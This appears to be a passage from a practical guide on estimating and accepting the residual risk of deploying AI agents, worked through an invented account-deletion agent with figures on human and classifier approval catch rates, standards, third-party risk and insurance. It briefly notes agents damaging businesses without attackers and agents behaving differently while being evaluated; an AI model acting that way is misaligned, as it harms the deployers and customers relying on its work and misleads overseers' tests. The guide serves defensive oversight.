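Even a good approval step lets some harmful actions through. Before switching an agent on, a deployer has to estimate the losses its safeguards won't prevent (the residual risk) and decide whether to accept them. IMDA warns that some risk will always remain and leaves each organisation to judge whether that level is tolerable.

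### From a description to a signature

The deployer can reach that judgement in eight steps:

1. Describe what the agent is for, which systems it can reach and who could be harmed.
2. List the ways it could fail.
3. Estimate how likely each failure is and what it would cost without safeguards.
4. Choose safeguards.
5. Estimate the likelihood and cost again with the safeguards in place.
6. Compare the result with a limit that the business fixed beforehand.
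7. Name the person who accepts what remains.
8. Set a review date.

The business should set the limit before anyone estimates the loss. If a team has already estimated a loss of $22,000 a year, a limit of $25,000 will seem reasonable to everyone who wants the project to go ahead.

Incident reports are useful for the second step. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by Cyera, which sells data security software, counts 344 verified cases of agents damaging businesses between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of them there was no outside attacker, so the deployer should list the agent's own mistakes as well as possible attacks. Like other incident counts, the report doesn't give a failure rate.

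For the third step, IMDA lists factors that raise the impact or likelihood of a failure. The table applies them to an invented software firm whose agent deletes unwanted accounts from a live customer database when staff ask it to.

| Factor | What it affects | The deletion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error in this kind of work | Impact | Low, because customers rely on the records |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Yes, customers' names and contact details |
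| Scope of actions | Impact | It can delete, but only through one tool |
| Reversibility | Impact | Poor, unless the firm adds a recovery period |
| Access to external systems | Both: the agent could leak data or disrupt them, and they expose it to attack | None |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | High, because it decides which accounts are "old" |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Few steps, but vague requests |
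| Outside supplier | Likelihood | Yes, and the firm can't see how the supplier tests the model |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Low, with one agent working alone |

The factors suggest what to change, though they don't produce a numerical estimate of the risk. The firm could add a recovery period or decide for itself what counts as "old". IMDA also notes that a fixed procedure suits some tasks better than an agent, and a scheduled script could probably handle much of this task.

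### What the standards require

Under ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risks of any kind, an organisation treats a risk, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treats it again if not. The standard is guidance, so each organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) builds on ISO's definitions in its voluntary AI framework, which it is now revising. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It says that deployment should stop if the risk is unacceptable, but does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organisations to document their tolerance, show that the residual risk is within it, and record any risks they can't measure. Recording these matters for agents because an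 unmeasured risk can easily appear as zero in a spreadsheet.

The EU's AI Act regulates residual risk only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is "judged to be acceptable". It must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so it can't rely on a warning instead of fixing a design flaw. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against thresholds set in advance.

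The article covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the deletion agent would normally fall outside it. It also doesn't define "acceptable". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while legislators were still debating the text, called the Commission's original approach unworkable. It argued for a reasonableness test that weighs costs against benefits, with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected. The Commission's original text required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. The final text is less strict, but it still gives no figure for acceptable risk.

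### Ten thousand deletions a year

Suppose the firm's agent makes 10,000 deletions a year, one in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong deletion costs $20,000. The firm can expect ten mistakes and a loss of $200,000 a year. It has already set limits of $25,000 on its expected annual loss and $250,000 on the loss from any single event.

With a safeguard that catches a share *d* of the mistakes, the expected yearly loss is:

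*deletions* × *error rate* × (1 − *d*) × *loss per mistake*

The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, which were 13.6% for people and 89% for the classifier. The safeguard costs are invented: $2 for each human review, $1,000 a year for the classifier (including time spent on its false alarms) and $3,000 a year to keep deleted accounts recoverable.

| Safeguard | Mistakes that go ahead | Loss from each | Expected yearly loss | Yearly cost of safeguard | Total |
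|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| A person approves every deletion | 8.64 | $20,000 | $172,800 | $20,000 | $192,800 |
| A classifier checks every deletion | 1.1 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $1,000 | $23,000 |
| Recoverable deletion, no reviewer | 10 | $500 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Recoverable deletion and a classifier | 1.1 | $500 | $550 | $4,000 | $4,550 |

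Human approval prevents $27,200 of losses but takes $20,000 of staff time, so it barely pays for itself, and the remaining risk is still far above the firm's limit. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, approval costs more than it saves once each review takes longer than about 2 minutes 43 seconds. Spending five minutes per review to check whether the customer still uses the account would cost $50,000 a year, and reviewers would have to catch at least a quarter of the mistakes to justify that cost.

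Recoverable deletion does much better, as long as staff notice mistakes before the recovery period ends. If they miss one mistake in 20 and each missed mistake costs the full $20,000, the expected loss rises from $5,000 to $14,750. If they miss one in ten, it reaches $24,500, just under the limit. The firm therefore needs to know how quickly people notice a missing account, which is easier to find out than how often an agent will make a mistake.

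### Why the catch rates may not carry over

The published rates come from clearly dangerous coding commands, whereas the firm's agent makes ordinary-looking requests to delete the wrong accounts. Staff who know the customers might catch far more than 13.6% of these mistakes, and the classifier might catch far fewer than 89%. If it missed 70.3% of them, as Claude Code's classifier did in the independent test with vaguely worded requests, the firm would still lose $140,600 a year. To keep losses within the $25,000 limit, the classifier has to catch at least 87.5% of the mistakes, which is only 1.5 percentage points below the published rate.

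A catch rate also measures the share of mistakes caught, not the share of losses prevented. Suppose nine of the ten mistakes cost $1,000 each and the tenth costs $191,000, so the average is still $20,000. A classifier that catches only the nine small mistakes has a catch rate of 90%, but the firm loses $191,000.

A second safeguard adds less if it misses the same things as the first. If the person and the classifier made independent errors, together they would miss 86.4% of 11%, or about 9.5%, leaving $19,000 of losses a year. In Anthropic's experiment, both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4%, which would leave about $20,900. On those figures, adding a person to the classifier prevents only about $1,100 of losses a year, for $20,000 of staff time. A reviewer with information that the classifier lacks should prevent more, and the firm can test whether it does by using decoys.

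### Where the average misleads

Suppose the firm has a second agent that makes no small mistakes but has a 2% chance each year of wiping the main database and its backups, which would cost $10 million. Its expected loss is also $200,000 a year. A firm with $3 million in reserves can pay for ten $20,000 mistakes, but a $10 million loss would close it. The chance of that loss within ten years is about 18%.

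This is why the firm needs a limit on the loss from a single event as well as on the average yearly loss. Scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying them has the same weakness, because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can both score 5. It is also very hard to tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance, so limiting the size of the loss, for instance with a backup the agent can't reach, is usually more reliable than estimating the probability.

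An average loss also doesn't show whether failures are likely to happen together. A company might run 100 copies of an agent, each with a 1% chance of a $20,000 failure this year. Its expected loss is $20,000 whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more copies fail is less than one in ten million. If all the copies run on one model and the only risk is a faulty update that would break them all, there is a 1% chance of losing $2 million at once.

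Buying agents from several suppliers may not reduce the risk much, because more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). A business can at least keep a failure from spreading. For example, IMDA reports that the pharmaceutical company MSD by default lets agents built into its suppliers' software act only within that software.

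A short record of success is easy to overrate. Suppose the firm tests 3,000 deletions and none is wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. So at 95% confidence, the firm can rule out only error rates above about 0.1%, and errors at that rate would cost it $200,000 a year.

As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials with no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with the record is about 3 divided by *n*. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the firm would need 30,000 trials without a failure, which is three years of the agent's normal work.

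Even that holds only if the trials resemble real use and don't all repeat the same easy request. NIST cautions that results from a controlled environment may differ from those in operation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that agents may behave differently while being evaluated. If the supplier replaces the model, much of the old record describes a different agent. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to have the same trouble with their loss data. They estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so statistics from past claims soon go out of date.

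### Who may accept a risk to someone else

A business that risks only its own data can decide for itself whether to accept the risk. But NIST points out that residual risk directly affects users and other people. In the deletion case, suppose $5,000 of each $20,000 loss falls on the firm and $15,000 on its customers. If the firm counts only its own expected loss of $50,000 a year, it will refuse to pay $60,000 for a safeguard that would prevent the full $200,000 in expected losses.

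Counting everyone's losses corrects that error, but it doesn't settle whether the firm may impose the risk. The firm gets the savings from the agent, while a customer may face a small chance of losing their records and get no benefit.

There is good reason not to require consent from everyone an agent puts at risk. Almost every useful activity puts strangers at some risk. Delivery vans occasionally hit people, and nobody asks every pedestrian for permission. If everyone had to consent, one person could veto an agent that benefits thousands. But the business still has to give some justification for imposing the risk, and three are worth considering.

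Consent is convincing when customers understand what the agent may do and can choose a service without the agent, but it is weak if they are notified only in terms that few of them read. It also doesn't cover outsiders, such as a customer's own clients.

A business can also argue that people are no worse off than before. If staff used to make 20 mistakes in 10,000 deletions and the agent makes 10, customers as a group are safer. This is the best argument for accepting risks to outsiders, because it doesn't depend on anyone having signed to accept them. However, it requires a fair comparison with the same kind of work, and NIST notes that such human baselines are hard to establish. The argument also fails if the agent replaces many small mistakes with one enormous one.

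Compensation can justify some risks if the business can pay it. For example, it can cover the cost of rebuilding an order history, but it can't make a leaked medical record private again.

A deployer should accept a risk to third parties only if it has counted their losses in full and adopted every safeguard that passes the Hand test. It should also have at least one of the following: their real consent, evidence that the agent leaves them no worse off, or, for losses that money can repair, a reliable way to pay. If it has none of these, it should narrow what the agent can do. The deployer can easily test its reasoning by asking some of the people affected, since they may value their records very differently than it does.

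NIST assigns responsibility for these decisions to a business's executive leaders. The person who accepts the risk should have the authority to stop the agent and a budget that would cover any loss. An engineer whose project depends on approval is a poor choice, and so is the employee who approves individual deletions. NIST also recommends that people who didn't build the system help assess it.

### Avoid, reduce, insure or accept

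NIST lists four responses to a risk: avoiding, mitigating, transferring and accepting it. Apart from the contract terms discussed earlier, insurance is the most common way to transfer a risk.

| Response | In the deletion case | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Take away the agent's power to delete | Mistakes by the staff or script that do the work instead |
| Reduce | Make deletions recoverable | About $5,000 a year, if staff notice mistakes in time |
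| Insure | Buy cover for the loss of the whole database | The excess, anything the policy excludes, and losses above its limit |
| Accept | Pay for small mistakes out of the budget | All of the remaining loss |

If a business can't limit the damage from a risk that could ruin it, it should avoid that risk. Otherwise it should reduce the risk until the next safeguard would cost more than it saves. Insurance suits rare, large losses. An insurer has to charge more than the average claim to cover its costs, so insuring $5,000 of small, predictable mistakes would waste money. But a firm that wouldn't survive a $10 million loss could sensibly pay $300,000 a year to cover a 2% chance of it, even though the expected loss is only $200,000.

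Insurance against the remaining risk may not be available. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable, including losses that are independent of each other, a limit on the largest possible loss, and a way to estimate likelihood and severity. The risks from agents that share a model and have a short record meet these three conditions poorly.

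### Insurance cover in 2026

Until recently, many businesses had some cover for AI losses because their policies didn't mention AI. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI", and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that it is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined to include models that produce text or code. An agent's tool call is text, so an insurer could argue that the exclusion applies to whatever the agent does with it.

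Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the AI exclusions. The exclusions may make little difference when an agent deletes a database, because standard American general liability policies already exclude electronic data from the property they cover. They would matter more if an agent ordered the wrong machine part and someone was hurt.

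Cyber insurance is the more natural place to look for cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their wording applies to AI rather than excluding it. But most policies assume a security event such as a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) illustrates the problem with PocketOS, where the agent used a valid token and there was no attacker. There may therefore have been nothing to trigger the policy.

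The same article warns that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. For the firm facing a $10 million loss, that would leave 95% of the loss uninsured. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for two of the losses a deployer would most like to insure: failures that hit many businesses at once, and costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed.

Other policies may not fill the gap. According to Infosecurity Magazine, major insurers have asked regulators to approve exclusions in professional and directors' liability policies, some of which would bar any claim resulting from the use of AI. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy independently, so a business can hold several and still not be fully covered.

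Armilla AI (2026) announced specialist policies that cover autonomous agents, with limits of up to $25 million per organisation, backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market. However, Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* reports that specialist insurers, particularly at Lloyd's, often still decline risks from language models as too unpredictable to price. Both can be true, since a few insurers may offer cover that others refuse. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, but they worked mainly from public descriptions and warn that the contracts may differ. An advertisement that promises cover for "AI errors" is therefore not enough to rely on.

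Many businesses may not know whether their insurance covers AI risk. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell risk evidence to insurers, says most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies and many have lost cover without noticing. Insurers may be misjudging the risk. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, but the report's other contributors include researchers and staff from several insurers.

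CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for failures that hit many businesses at once. Until one exists, a deployer should assume it will bear much of the loss from such a failure itself.

Before relying on an insurance policy, the deployer should ask the insurer in writing whether it will pay, and how much, if the deployer's own agent deletes the deployer's database using a valid credential, with no attacker involved. The deployer should ask separately about claims from customers, because a policy that covers its own losses may not cover its liability to others.

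### A one-page acceptance record

EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* summarises NIST's advice on what to write down. A business should note which residual risks it has accepted, transferred or only slightly reduced, and document how it made those decisions. For the deletion agent, all of this can fit on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Deletes unwanted accounts from the live customer database when staff ask; about 10,000 deletions a year |
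| Version | Model, instructions and permissions as they stood on 1 December 2026 |
| Main failure | Deletes accounts that customers still use |
| Before safeguards | 10 mistakes a year at $20,000 each: $200,000 |
| Safeguards | 30-day recovery period that the agent can't shorten; daily cap on deletions; nightly backup under a separate credential |
| After safeguards | $5,000 a year if staff notice every mistake in time; $14,750 if they miss one in 20 |
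| Largest plausible single loss | $150,000, if a full day's deletions are wrong and the recovery period fails |
| Limits, set on 3 November | $25,000 a year; $250,000 for one event |
| Weak points in the evidence | No errors in 3,000 tests, so the rate could still be 0.1%; the one-in-20 figure is a guess |
| Third parties | Customers would bear three-quarters of each loss; staff made 20 mistakes per 10,000 deletions before the agent; the firm will pay customers' recovery costs |
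| Insurance | None for this loss; the insurer confirmed that the cyber policy requires an attacker |
| Not accepted | Any deletion of backups or payment records |
| Accepted by | Elena Park, chief operating officer, who can stop the agent at any time |
| Checked by | Tomas Reyes, finance, who did not help build the agent |
| Dates | Accepted 5 December 2026; expires 5 March 2027 |

A project team will be most tempted to leave out the line on weak points. Without that line, Park might mistake the $5,000 estimate for a measurement and never ask how quickly customers notice a missing account.

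The acceptance should end before its expiry date if the facts behind it change. In this case, any of these events would cancel it:

- the supplier changes the model, or the firm changes the agent's instructions, tools or permissions;
- the agent starts to handle a new kind of data, or many more deletions than planned;
- a test restoration fails, or someone shortens the recovery period;
- the agent makes four or more wrong deletions in a month, or one event costs more than $50,000;
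- a contract or insurance policy changes in a way that leaves more of the loss with the firm or its customers;
- the person who accepted the risk leaves or loses the authority to stop the agent.

The threshold of four mistakes in a month is based on the estimate of ten a year. At that rate, four or more would happen by chance in only about 1% of months, so a month like that suggests the estimate is wrong. A threshold of two would cancel the acceptance in about one month in five even if the rate were still ten a year.

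When an acceptance ends, the agent should lose its power to delete until someone signs a new record, so the firm needs another way to do the work in the meantime. If the supplier updates the model every few weeks, repeating the whole assessment each time would be impractical. The firm could instead rerun a fixed set of tests, check that recovery still works, and have Park sign a short renewal. This works only if the firm's contract entitles it to notice of updates.
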